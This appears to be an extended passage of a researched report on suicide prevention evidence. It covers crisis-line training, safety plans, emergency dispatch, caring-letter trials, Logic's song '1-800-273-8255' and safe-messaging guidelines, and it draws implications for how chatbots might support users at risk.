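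Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST) teaches helpers to talk with people at risk of suicide. It resembles gatekeeper training, which prepares laypeople to ask about suicide and connect people to help. The Lifeline introduced ASIST in stages, so some centres waited while others trained, which allowed a randomised trial. *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training* (Gould, Cross and colleagues, 2013) analysed 1,507 monitored calls from 1,410 suicidal people to 17 centres. The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end of the call were 74% higher with an ASIST-trained helper than with one who lacked the training. The odds of seeming less overwhelmed were 46% higher, and the odds of seeming more hopeful were 35% higher.

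The trial randomised training because it would be unethical to assign suicidal callers to get no answer. It still provides some evidence that calls help, because if callers simply calmed down over time, it would make no difference who answered. However, trained helpers kept callers on the line longer, so part of the improvement could come from the extra time.

*ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), a summary by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, reports that ASIST-trained helpers were more likely than other helpers to explore reasons for living, ambivalence about dying, and the friends or relatives a caller could turn to. They were no more likely to show empathy or build rapport, and no more thorough in asking about plans and past attempts. Callers therefore seem to have benefited from something besides a sympathetic manner, and a company that tuned its chatbot only to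 sound warm would leave that out.

Not every course has this effect. Training counsellors at a Dutch chat helpline in motivational interviewing, a technique for strengthening a person's own reasons to change, made no significant difference among 756 users. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026), the newest review of such services, includes the study.

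### The safety plan and the follow-up call

Clinicians used to ask suicidal patients to sign a "no-suicide contract", which recorded what they promised not to do. A safety plan instead sets out what the person will do when the thoughts return. The best-known version, by Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, has six steps, which Jobes and Chalker (2019), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, describe:

1. recognising what sets off a crisis;
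2. things to do alone to get through it;
3. people who can provide distraction;
4. people to ask for support;
5. professionals to contact;
6. making the surroundings safer.

The first step of the woman's plan might list lying awake after a rejection email, and the fourth might list her sister. The helper's job is to get her to supply these entries herself, because she will have to use them.

The main evidence comes from hospitals. Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) followed 1,640 patients who went to nine emergency departments for US veterans with suicidal concerns and did not need admission. At five of the hospitals, staff wrote a safety plan with each patient and then phoned at least twice to check on risk, review the plan and encourage treatment. The other four gave usual care. Over six months, 3.0% of patients who received the plan and calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with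 5.3% of those who received usual care. That is about one fewer patient showing suicidal behaviour for every 44 who received the plan and calls. Patients with a plan also had about twice the odds of attending an outpatient mental health appointment.

The hospitals were not randomised, so other differences between them could explain some of the gap, and the study can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls. A randomised trial of a similar plan, written on an index card, strengthens the case for such plans. Among roughly 100 US soldiers, the plan reduced suicide attempts by 76% over six months compared with a no-suicide contract, though a trial that small includes only a handful of attempts.

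Two-thirds of the Lifeline callers interviewed for the 2025 study had agreed on a plan for future crises. Of these, 73% said the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57% of callers without a plan. The plan made no detectable difference to whether suicidal thoughts came back. Its purpose is to keep someone safe when they do, so this isn't necessarily a failure, but the interviews didn't measure whether it kept callers safe.

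Before hanging up, the helper may offer to call again. In 2008 the US government began funding crisis centres to make these follow-up calls. Of 550 people who received them, about 80% later told researchers that the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. A follow-up caller asks how the person is and expects an answer, whereas "caring contacts" are brief messages of concern that require no reply.

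### Emergency help without consent

Under the Lifeline's rules, a helper must look for the least invasive step that will keep the caller alive. If the caller is in immediate danger, the helper first tries to agree on a step with her, such as putting distance between herself and anything she could use to harm herself, waking someone in the house, or accepting an ambulance. The helper sends emergency services without her consent only if nothing else will work.

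In the 2016 study, 132 helpers filled in a form after every call in which they judged the risk to be imminent. They recorded 491 such calls over most of 2012. Callers agreed to at least one safety step on 76% of these calls. On 39%, the danger fell enough that helpers decided no emergency service was needed. Helpers sent emergency services with the caller's agreement on 19% of calls and without it on 25%.

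A suicide attempt was already under way on 99 of the calls, and emergency services went out on 76 of those. In the silent monitoring published in 2007, researchers knew of a dispatch in only six of 33 such calls, while eight other callers changed their minds. In the other 19, the monitors saw no reduction in the danger. The later study relied on helpers' descriptions of their own calls rather than silent monitoring, but the increase in the share of calls with a known dispatch is large.

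Helpers' experience also seemed to matter. Volunteers acted without consent on 43% of their imminent-risk calls and paid staff on 24%, and helpers who spent more hours a week on the phones did so less often. Helpers acted without consent on 18% of calls when they felt the caller was engaged in the conversation, and on 54% when they felt the caller was not. A good conversation may make it unnecessary to act without consent, or the people in greatest danger may be the hardest to engage. The forms don't show which explanation is right, and nobody followed up with these callers to learn whether they survived.

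Sending police can save a caller's life, but the Lifeline's policy warns that an involuntary rescue can also traumatise her and discourage her from seeking help again. Jobes and Chalker cite evidence that fear of hospital may lead patients to hide suicidal thoughts from their clinicians. Helplines for young people face a further problem when a caller won't say where she is. In *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, helpline staff described having to stay calm and keep offering support after a caller had declined to involve outside services.

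### How callers fare afterwards

In a 2007 study by Gould and colleagues, callers to eight centres rated their state at the start and end of the call. Their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell. Researchers reached 380 of the 1,085 suicidal callers within about three weeks. By then, hopelessness and pain had fallen further, but intent to die had not, and 43% reported suicidal thoughts since the call. A caller's intent to die at the end of the call was the best predictor of later suicidality.

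In the 2025 study's interviews, held an average of 13 days after the call, 98% of callers said the call had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, either a little or a lot. The 88% figure shouldn't be taken literally, because 111 callers said in the same interviews that they had been "not at all likely" to act on their suicidal thoughts. Only 44 callers said the question about being stopped didn't apply to them, and seven said the call hadn't stopped them at all. More than 50 people must have said both that they were not at all likely to act and that the call had stopped them. They may have meant that the call helped them out of a frightening state of mind, which is valuable but different from preventing a death.

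The interview sample was also skewed towards favourable cases. Helpers chose whom to approach and left out anyone who had needed emergency services. Of the 1,169 callers they approached, 23% refused to be contacted, and interviewers then failed to reach or recruit almost a third of those eligible. The study received its funding through Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs the Lifeline.

Its comparisons between callers are more useful for designing a chatbot. Callers who felt that the helper had connected with them, solved problems with them and worked on their safety reported better results on every measure, including fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards. A referral to mental health services, which about half received, made no detectable difference on any measure. Grateful callers may remember the helper more favourably, and 13 days gives a new therapist little time to help. Even so, the result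 for referrals is consistent with the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, which found no clear link between a chatbot suggesting professional help and a user contacting a professional.

*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Munfakh and colleagues, 2012) found that only about half of the callers who received a mental health referral used care afterwards. Callers who were not already in treatment were less likely to follow through (26%) than those who were (77%).

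About 41% of callers in the 2025 study had suicidal thoughts again, close to the 43% in the 2007 study, despite years of new training and rules. The two groups may differ, but many people evidently still have the troubles they called about after a single conversation. Other studies find smaller immediate effects. When monitors rated 1,206 calls to centres in Quebec, the urgency of the caller's suicidal thoughts fell in 16% of calls, stayed the same in 76% and rose in 8%. Ratings could not fall for callers who began at the bottom of the scale. Researchers had results a week later for fewer than one caller in ten.

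Hoffberg and colleagues judged 80% of the studies in their review to be at high risk of bias, often because the studies left out the callers in most danger, lost many people before follow-up, or had no comparison group. Comparing callers with the general population is misleading because people in trouble are more likely to call. That is almost certainly why older people who had used a helpline in Hong Kong died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of other people their age.

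Chatbots work in text, so the evidence on text-based crisis services is especially relevant. In their review, Spahn and colleagues found that distress consistently fell during exchanges with trained counsellors, much as it does on the phone, although most of the evidence covers only the short term. In a survey of the Lifeline's chat service, two-thirds of suicidal users found it helpful and 45% felt less suicidal by the end. The review's one exception was a moderated Dutch forum where suicidal people wrote to each other. There, 35% felt better afterwards and 12% felt worse, and some users found other people's posts distressing. Help seems able to work by text, but much depends on who is replying.

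### Deaths after the launch of 988

Interviews can't show whether a crisis line prevents deaths. In a study published in April 2026, Patel and colleagues used death records from 1999 to 2022 to forecast how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without 988, then compared the forecast with actual deaths through 2024. They expected 39,901 deaths and counted 35,529, or 11% fewer, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026).

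A forecast of this kind can't separate the effect of 988 from everything else that changed after July 2022, and the suicide rate has been falling across the US population. The differences between states are stronger evidence. Deaths were 18.2% below the forecast in the states where answered calls had risen most, and 10.6% below it where calls had risen least. That gap is what one would expect if the line saved lives, though states that answered more calls may also have spent more on other mental health care. Newsday reports that the researchers also found a smaller drop among people over 65, who use the line less, and no similar change in England, which had no comparable line. The study makes it more plausible that 988 prevents deaths, but it can't show how many of the 4,372 fewer deaths than forecast are due to the line, or which part of a call helps.

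### What a chatbot could copy

A chatbot can ask the woman directly whether she is thinking of killing herself, and this is probably the easiest improvement. Asking also helps with false alarms, since a user whom the software has wrongly flagged can say so. A "no" doesn't prove that she is safe, but it is better evidence than her writing style.

A chatbot can also ask a user about her reasons for living and for dying, and help her think of people she could turn to. It is well suited to helping her draft a safety plan, because the plan is a short text that she has to write in her own words and keep. Koko, a mental health nonprofit, already offers a digital safety plan. However, the crisis-line studies looked at trained people, so their results are a reason to test these behaviours in chatbots but don't show that they work when a chatbot does them.

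Judging immediate danger is harder to transfer to a chatbot. A chatbot can ask about intent and plans, but it can't hear slurred speech or a long silence, and helpers believed that almost a quarter of their imminent-risk callers were intoxicated. A human counsellor working by text can't hear these either, but can consult a supervisor and be held accountable for the decision. A follow-up message can be scheduled for Thursday, but someone has to be ready to respond if the woman replies that things are worse. Emergency dispatch requires her location, a link to local services, and a person who has already tried everything less drastic. A company that lacks these can't offer the last steps of a crisis call, and its chatbot shouldn't imply otherwise.

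A chatbot can make a referral to a crisis line easier to accept. A user may be afraid to call 988 because she thinks the police will come to her door. The chatbot can tell her that helpers first try to agree on a plan with the caller, and that they send emergency services without consent only as a last resort. It should not promise her that this never happens.

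## Caring letters: whether continued contact prevents suicide

About four in ten people who call a crisis line have suicidal thoughts again within weeks. One cheap way to stay in touch with them is to send a short, friendly letter that contains no requests. Jerome Motto, the San Francisco psychiatrist who first tested the idea, remembered how much letters had helped him while he served overseas in the Second World War, even letters from people he hardly knew, according to the University of Washington's *Caring letters show mixed results for veterans in crisis*.

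### Twenty-four letters in five years

Between 1969 and 1974, Motto's team interviewed 3,005 people who had been admitted to nine psychiatric units in San Francisco because they were depressed or suicidal. Each interview took two to four hours. Thirty days after each patient went home, the team checked whether they were in treatment. Motto and Bostrom (2001) report in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* that 843 of those the team reached had refused treatment or dropped out. The team randomly assigned 389 of them to receive letters and 454 to receive no further contact.

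The letters came from the person who had interviewed the patient in hospital. In a typical one, the interviewer wrote that it had been some time since the patient's stay, that the staff hoped things were going well, and that they would be glad of a note if the patient felt like sending one. Staff typed each letter individually, varied the wording and responded to anything the patient had written back. They avoided asking for information or suggesting that the patient do anything. They sent letters monthly for four months, every two months for the next eight months, and every three months for four more years.

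| Years after discharge | Suicides, letters (389 people) | Suicides, no letters (454 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (1.0%) | 10 (2.2%) |
| 2 | 7 (1.8%) | 16 (3.5%) |
| 3 | 9 (2.3%) | 19 (4.2%) |
| 4 | 11 (2.8%) | 21 (4.6%) |
| 5 | 15 (3.9%) | 21 (4.6%) |
| 10 | 19 (4.9%) | 25 (5.5%) |
| 15 | 25 (6.4%) | 26 (5.7%) |

The figures are cumulative. At two years, there was one fewer death for every 58 people sent letters, which would be a large benefit for such an inexpensive intervention. But that estimate is based on only seven deaths among people who were sent letters and sixteen among those who weren't. Motto and Bostrom report a p-value of 0.043 from a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. A conventional two-tailed test would give about 0.09, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Over the full five years, even the one-tailed test found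 no significant difference.

The unequal group sizes are also a little odd. Assigning each patient by coin toss would produce a gap of 65 or more only about one time in 40. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but it defines the letter group as everyone the team "contacted at all", so it may have left out patients who were assigned letters but never reached. That would make the letters look more effective than they were if people who are hard to reach are at higher risk, which they probably are. Among the 223 patients who had died within 30 days, could not be found or never answered the team's inquiries, 15.7% died by suicide within five years.

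The gap in suicide rates between the two groups began to close before the letters stopped. In the fifth year, four people in the letter group died by suicide and nobody in the other group did. Over the next ten years there were ten more suicides in the letter group and five in the other, and by year 14 the rates had converged. Motto and Bostrom think the protection weakened as letters became less frequent and disappeared after they ended. The numbers are consistent with that explanation, but also with the early gap being partly luck. Even if the letters only postponed some deaths, that would still matter because those people would have gained years of life.

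About a quarter of the patients wrote back to say they appreciated the letters, and only 11 asked the team to stop. One patient called the letter writer "the most persistent son of a bitch I've ever encountered" and took the persistence as proof of sincerity. Others were embarrassed that they had refused treatment and asked the letter writer to help them return to it.

### Postcards, calls and texts

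Later researchers have not clearly reproduced the effect on deaths. In *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues pooled six randomised trials modelled on Motto's, with 6,218 participants in four countries. People who received messages made fewer suicide attempts in the first year, but the data on deaths were consistent with either a decrease or an increase. In *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care*, Britton, Berrouiguet and colleagues (2022) interpreted this as no overall effect on suicide. They added that after two years, two trials pointed to a lower risk of suicide and one to a higher risk.

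Suicide is rare enough, even among recent psychiatric patients, that a trial of more than a thousand people can be too small to show whether continued contact prevents it. *Caring E-mails for Military and Veteran Suicide Prevention* (2019) randomised 1,318 US military and veteran inpatients to 13 e-mails over two years or to usual care. Three people in the e-mail group died by suicide, compared with seven in the usual-care group. The difference is in the same direction as Motto's, but ten deaths are too few to establish an effect. The e-mails made no significant difference to hospital readmissions.

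Self-harm is more common than suicide and therefore easier to study. Milner, Spittal and colleagues (2016), in *Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations*, list the results of trials of postcards, calls and crisis cards:

- In Iran, postcards reduced suicide attempts over a year among 2,300 patients.
- In Australia and New Zealand, postcards did not significantly reduce the share of patients who harmed themselves again, but they did reduce the number of repeat episodes. They may have helped mainly the few people who return to hospital many times.
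- Phone calls reduced attempts in an Indian trial with 680 people but made no difference in a Swedish one with 216.
- In Manchester, patients who received a leaflet, calls and letters came back with self-harm significantly more often than those who did not. The researchers suggested that the contact had made them readier to go to hospital, which would turn unrecorded episodes into recorded ones.

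The World Health Organization's trial is the main other evidence that contact might prevent deaths. In five countries, it gave people who had attempted suicide an information session of about an hour, followed by nine contacts. Among 1,867 participants, deaths by suicide over 18 months were significantly less common with this programme than with usual care. But attempts went up at three of the sites and down at two, so it is hard to say what the programme did. The trial also can't isolate the effect of contact, because the programme included the information session.

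Katherine Anne Comtois and colleagues tested text messages with more than 600 US soldiers and Marines at risk of suicide. Sending 11 texts over a year made no difference to the trial's main outcomes, which included current suicidal thoughts. Of those who received texts, 9% attempted suicide, compared with 15% of the others, but this was a secondary outcome. That makes it weaker evidence, because a trial with many outcomes is likely to produce a favourable one by chance. In an editorial quoted in Task & Purpose's *Yes, your supportive texts to your battle buddy*, Murray Stein and colleagues doubted that 11 texts could do much to increase the sense of belonging of soldiers who already live among other people.

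The study closest to the situation of people who have just reached out for help is of callers to the Veterans Crisis Line. From June 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs mailed callers nine cards over a year, each with a list of resources. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024) compared 87,926 callers who were sent cards with 139,576 who were not, most of whom had called before the programme began. In the year after the call, 7.7% of those sent cards and 7.8% of the others attempted suicide. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the rate of attempts was 2% higher among those sent cards, with a margin of error from 5% lower to 9% higher.

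Callers weren't randomly assigned to receive cards, and the pandemic fell between the two groups, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. A benefit as large as the one in Motto's first two years would be hard to miss in a study of this size. A later analysis of 186,514 callers, covered in MDedge's *What effect can caring message intervention have*, found no link between the cards and deaths either.

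Reger and colleagues did find that callers who were sent cards used more mental health care, but only after statistical adjustment. In the following year, 71% of them had an outpatient mental health visit, compared with 75% of the other callers, though they had also been less likely to have one in the year before. After adjustment for this and other differences, they started outpatient mental health care at a 19% higher rate. NAMI's *Study Reviews Suicide Intervention for Veterans* describes a study in which most of the 23 recipients interviewed said the cards had a positive effect on them. People can value a card that doesn't change whether they attempt suicide, so a chatbot company shouldn't treat grateful feedback as evidence of safety.

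### The 2026 review

The newest synthesis, *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It covers 36 randomised trials with adults who had attempted suicide. In the 23 trials that reported further attempts, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with the intervention (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95).

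If 15 of every 100 patients would otherwise make another attempt during the follow-up, which averaged ten months, an odds ratio of 0.72 would reduce this to about 11 (confidence interval 9 to 14). But small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. To allow for this, Homan and colleagues used trim-and-fill, which estimates the missing trials from lopsidedness in the published results. It added four trials and raised the odds ratio to 0.84 (0.61 to 1.15), or about 13 patients in 100 (10 to 17). The corrected result is therefore compatible with no benefit. Homan and colleagues point out that the method is unreliable when trials differ as much as these do, and that a separate test found no significant sign of missing trials. They may be right, but the evidence for a benefit then depends on the assumption that no trials are missing.

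Suicidal thoughts fell by 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect. The average person who received an intervention had milder suicidal thoughts than about 58% of the comparison group, and this advantage shrank over time. The interventions had no reliable effect on whether people connected with mental health services.

The review contains less evidence about letters than its title suggests. Seventeen of the 36 trials tested brief psychotherapy of up to 12 sessions, and only 11 tested remote contacts such as calls and postcards. The rest combined the two or tested something else, such as a short hospital stay. The review gives separate results on further attempts for therapy and for the combinations, but not for contacts alone. It also leaves out Motto's trial and the studies of Australian and Iranian postcards and US military texts and e-mails.

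The review also reports its evidence inconsistently. The abstract rates the certainty of the finding on further attempts as moderate, while the body of the paper rates the evidence on every outcome as low or very low. The review rates the World Health Organization trial at high risk of bias. It also counts the Manchester pilot among the trials in which contact reduced self-harm, whereas Milner and colleagues record a significant increase. The review supports some brief intervention after a suicide attempt, but a company couldn't use it to justify sending messages in particular.

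### Why a letter might help

Motto expected the letters to work by making people feel less alone. He also thought they would work only if the concerned person initiated the contact and demanded nothing in the letter. A patient who has turned down treatment can accept such a letter without giving in to anyone. If she throws it away, she will still be sent another.

Milner and colleagues sorted other researchers' explanations of how contact might help into three kinds. Contact might give people a sense of support, teach them where to find help, or help them learn other ways to respond to a crisis. Researchers mostly proposed these explanations to account for results they already had. In the Iranian trial, people who saw no value in the postcards were almost twice as likely to report suicidal thoughts as those who saw some. The postcards may have worked because recipients believed in them, but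 people who feel worse may also see less value in a postcard.

Wright, Evanson and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* that nobody had formally tested the theory that the messages work by creating a feeling of connection. They designed their trial to test it. They aim to send 13 texts over a year to stressed or distressed veterans and service members, and to ask some of them several times a day, for a week at a time, how much they feel they matter to others and how much they want to live. Results are due in winter 2027.

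One small trial did test whether the kind words make a difference. Holman, Steinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Caring Contacts to Reduce Psychiatric Morbidity Following Hospitalization During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, sent 100 Toronto patients three messages after they left hospital. Half received words of hope and encouragement, emergency numbers and a link to a symptom questionnaire, while the other half received only the numbers and the link. Symptoms worsened in both groups, with no significant difference. A trial of 100 people could easily miss a modest effect, and every message asked the patient to answer 25 questions, so nobody received an undemanding letter like Motto's.

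Reger and colleagues also tested whether the sender matters, by randomly assigning veterans to receive cards signed by either a clinician or a fellow veteran. The rates of suicide attempts were almost identical, at 7.6% and 7.4%. But the veterans had never met the person who signed their cards, whereas Motto's patients heard from someone who had spent hours listening to them. That could be why his letters seemed to work and the cards did not, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that this is a guess.

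### A message with no human author

A chatbot normally writes only after the user does. Its reply to the woman with the job application at 2 a.m., however kind, doesn't meet Motto's condition that the concerned person initiate contact. A company could meet that condition in form by scheduling a message for the following week, saying that things had sounded hard and that she needn't answer.

On her phone, that message would arrive among prompts from shops and games that also say they miss her. Wright and colleagues vary the time and day of their texts partly so that they don't look like spam. A chatbot company has another problem, because it gains when she reopens the app. If the message is meant to bring her back, it makes a demand of her. To stay close to Motto's design, the company would need to get her agreement beforehand, send a message she can read in full without opening the app, and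 give her an easy way to stop the messages. The wording would also have to be discreet, because coworkers might see it on her screen.

The person who writes is harder to replace. The patient who swore at the letter writer had noticed that somebody kept making an effort and got nothing for it, and concluded that the concern was real. A patient can't conclude the same from scheduled messages, because sending the twenty-fourth takes no more effort than sending the first.

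Whether an automated message can count as care depends partly on what the company's staff have done. The Veterans Crisis Line sent cards to tens of thousands of people who had never met the signatory, but the decision to send them was made by people who were worried about callers. A chatbot company whose staff set up check-ins for the same reason could truthfully tell users that it checks in on people who have had a hard time. That is care in a thin sense, more like a charity's than a friend's. It wouldn't mean that anyone remembers this particular woman, so the message shouldn't imply that anyone does.

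An automated message might even suit some users better, because many people turn to AI to avoid burdening anyone, and nobody has to write an automated message. But for the same reason, it gives the woman no evidence against her belief that she is a burden. A text from her sister would give her some, because her sister chose to send it.

When recipients wrote back, Motto's team answered. Wright and colleagues stress that their method is "not designed as an automated intervention". A person chooses the messages and replies individually, using software to schedule messages and flag responses. Partway through the trial with soldiers and Marines, a rule change meant staff could send one additional encouraging reply. Results were stronger among those who joined after the change, according to MSRC, a US military suicide research consortium. Participants were not randomly assigned to join before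 or after it, so this is only a hint that answering matters. A chatbot could answer at any hour, while Wright's staff reply only during business hours, but it would have to respond well when someone writes that things are worse.

A company could also employ people to send the messages. Wright and colleagues believe that one person can keep up with hundreds of recipients. If each person wrote to 500, the company would need 2,400 staff to reach the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, and more if different people show those signs the following week. A very large company could employ that many, but strangers would learn who has disclosed suicidal thoughts, so users would have to agree to it.

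None of the trials described here compared a human sender with a machine. Only one of the 36 trials that Homan and colleagues reviewed used digital technology, an online worksheet for planning how to respond to urges, and it did not reduce self-harm. Britton and colleagues cite a more hopeful meta-analysis, in which self-guided digital programmes that dealt directly with suicide reduced suicidal thoughts. Software can apparently help without a human sender, but these programmes teach skills, and people don't have to believe that an exercise cares about them to benefit from it.

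This evidence gives a company good reason to offer check-ins to users who want them and to measure the results, but it is too weak to show that a company fails in its duty by sending none. A useful trial would randomly assign consenting users to receive messages from a named staff member, messages labelled as automatic, or no messages. If one user in 1,000 would otherwise attempt suicide during the trial, and messages cut the odds by Homan's uncorrected figure, they would avert one attempt for about every 3,600 recipients. Detecting that effect would take roughly 170,000 people in each group, almost twice the number who were sent cards by the Veterans Crisis Line in a year.

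## A song about a helpline: what safe-messaging studies show

A hit song can reach people at risk whom nobody has identified, as well as those who might receive caring letters because they have been in contact with a hospital or crisis line. In April 2017, the American rapper Logic released "1-800-273-8255", named after the number the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline used before 988. In the song, someone calls the Lifeline and tells the counsellor that they don't want to live any more. The video, released that August, shows a young Black man whose peers bully him for being gay. He calls the Lifeline at his lowest point, and his life improves. The song reached number three in the US charts. According to the public broadcaster GPB, John Draper, who ran the Lifeline, noticed a high volume of calls soon after the release. He later helped to measure the increase.

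### What happened to calls and deaths

In *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255" with Lifeline calls and suicides*, Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021) used daily counts of Lifeline calls and suicides in the United States from 2010 to 2018. They fitted a statistical model to the years before the song, then compared its forecasts with the actual counts on days when the song drew high public attention. They identified those days by counting tweets that mentioned both Logic and the title. Attention was high for three days after the release, for 28 days after Logic performed at the MTV Video Music Awards, and for three days after he performed at the Grammys.

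Over those 34 days, the Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than forecast, an increase of 6.9% (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 9.2%). There were 245 fewer suicides than forecast, a fall of 5.5%, but the confidence interval was wide, from 36 to 453.

The increase in calls is convincing. Calls rose in all three periods, and rose most after the MTV performance, which held attention longest. The fall in suicides is less certain, because it was significant only when the researchers combined all three periods, as they had planned to do. Tweets also peaked briefly twice more, when the video came out and when television news reported the rise in calls. Suicides were slightly above the forecast both times, and including those eight days made the overall fall non-significant. Calls hadn't clearly risen on those days either, so perhaps too few people were paying attention for the song to have any effect.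 But the fall in suicides still depends on which days the researchers include, so the finding needs repeating.

The two estimates are also hard to reconcile. If the extra calls explained the whole fall in suicides, they would have averted one death for every 40 calls, so about 2.5% of the callers would otherwise have died within weeks. Even among Motto's psychiatric patients who received no letters, only 2.2% died by suicide in the first year. People who phone a helpline because of a song are unlikely to be at greater risk than those patients were. Either the true fall was well below 245, or the song also helped people who never called, perhaps by encouraging them to talk to their families, as the man in the video does.

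Other events complicate the comparison. Four weeks before the song, Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama that broke the usual recommendations for portraying suicide and that earlier research had linked to more suicides among young people. National Suicide Prevention Week fell within the 28 days after the MTV performance. The model adjusted for both, but such adjustments are imperfect. Nobody knows whether the people who called had heard the song. Several of the researchers had also worked for or received money from the organisation that runs the Lifeline. In an editorial quoted by Medical Xpress (2021), Alexandra Pitman of University College London welcomed the findings but called for more work on how the song might have helped.

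### Imitation and its opposite

The song study tested the theory that suicides fall after stories about people who got through a crisis, known as the Papageno effect. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*. *Developing a Suicide Prevention Social Media Campaign With Young People* explains that Papageno thinks of suicide when he fears he has lost the woman he loves, until his friends help him find another way to cope. The opposite theory, the Werther effect, is that suicides rise after sensational or repeated coverage of a suicide. It is named after the hero of a 1774 novel by Goethe, whose death some young men reportedly imitated.

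The evidence for imitation is extensive. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled 14 studies of media reports of celebrity suicides and found that suicides rose by 13% afterward, usually over about a month. In 11 studies of reports that named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. These studies are observational too, and public grief might raise the number of suicides without imitation. But grief doesn't easily explain why the increase is larger for the reported method. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) also found a stronger response in South Korea among people of the same gender as the celebrity, which suggests that identifying with the celebrity plays a part.

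Coverage of suicide in general looks much less dangerous. Each additional article was associated with a change in suicides of only 0.2%, which could easily be chance, although most of those studies followed events for just a day. The content of a story seems to matter more than its subject. *Is the narrative the message?* reports that suicides fell after stories of coping, rose after stories with harmful features, and barely changed after stories with neither.

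Randomised trials can test more directly whether stories of coping help. Participants read an article, watch a video or visit a website about someone who got through a suicidal crisis, while a comparison group sees similar material on an unrelated subject, such as vaccination. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) uses the original data from eight such trials with 2,350 participants. Its main analysis covered 569 participants who were more vulnerable, from six trials of personal stories. Those who had seen a story scored 0.22 standard deviations lower for suicidal thoughts than the comparison group (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39), a small effect. Among all participants, the difference was 0.06 and could have been due to chance.

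Five of the six trials measured suicidal thoughts indirectly, four with questionnaires about reasons for living and one with a test of automatic associations. The sixth, which tested a three-hour television documentary for men, measured them directly. It was also the only one to measure results after four weeks, and it found almost no difference among the more vulnerable men (0.02 standard deviations). There is therefore little evidence that a story's effect lasts longer than a week. All eight trials took place in Austria or Australia, and members of the review team ran every one.

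In the trials, vulnerable people did not get worse on average after seeing a story of recovery, but the stories did not clearly make them more willing to seek help. Logic's song may have prompted calls when other stories did not because its title was the helpline's phone number.

### The rules and the evidence for each

The World Health Organization and many national bodies turn this research into guidelines for journalists. The main rules have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

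- Leave out details of the method. This rule has the strongest support, because of the 30% rise in suicides by a reported method. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* suggests that reading about a method may make it come to mind more readily for someone vulnerable.
- Don't present suicide as the result of a single cause. If a report blames a death on a lost job, a reader who has just lost one may see suicide as the natural next step. Suicide usually has several causes, so such a report is also misleading. None of the studies above tested this rule separately.
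- Don't romanticise or glorify the death, or keep returning to it. Celebrity suicides attract admiring, repeated coverage, and suicides rise afterwards, but researchers can't easily separate the effect of the tone from that of the person's fame.
- Tell stories of people who coped. The trials support this for vulnerable audiences, though the effect is small and may be brief.
- Tell people where to find help. The best evidence is the rise in calls after Logic's song, which combined a number with a story about using it.

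Many journalists don't know these guidelines, but a chatbot company could train a model to follow them in every conversation. So it matters a great deal whether the guidelines suit conversations.

### Helpline notices in search results

Search engines already apply the last rule automatically. Since 2010, Google has shown a helpline number above the results when a search contains certain words about suicide. Like a chatbot's canned crisis message, the notice is much the same for everyone who triggers it.

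Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, compared Google, which displayed helpline notices in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan, with Bing, which then displayed them only in the United States and the United Kingdom. They found no significant difference in how often people went on to search for suicide methods or for help. On Bing, 38.6% of people who clicked on a notice later made another search about suicide, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't click, a difference that could be due to chance. The notices therefore don't appear to drive people towards harmful material, though it isn't clear that they draw people away from it. Search records can't settle whether the notices help, because someone can call the number without clicking. Yom-Tov worked for Microsoft, which owns Bing.

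Calls are a better measure. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023), in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, cite US reports that notices increased calls by 10% in some instances. They also tested an advertisement for the Lifeline that appeared when Americans searched for suicide-related terms. Over 16 days, Google displayed it 16,505 times, people clicked it 664 times, and 101 calls followed, at $13.57 each. Google's own notice was probably on many of the same pages, so some callers may have passed over it. People often ignore anything on a web page that looks like a banner, and not everyone in a crisis wants to call a hotline.

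That is one call for every 163 displays. If a chatbot did as well with the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate, about 7,300 of them would call. That would be well worth the small expense, but more than 99% would not call. Chatbot users may respond quite differently from search engine users, so this only illustrates how many people might not call if a chatbot gave them nothing but a helpline number.

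Other services have the same difficulty. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) report in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that about 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. About 70% have high scores, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* describes a test of a smartphone tool that encourages people at risk to use crisis services. Participants thought the tool was easy to use but seldom used the services. Formal online help may even discourage some people. *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients* cites research in which suicidal people described such help as impersonal and short of new advice, and sometimes felt hopeless after using it.

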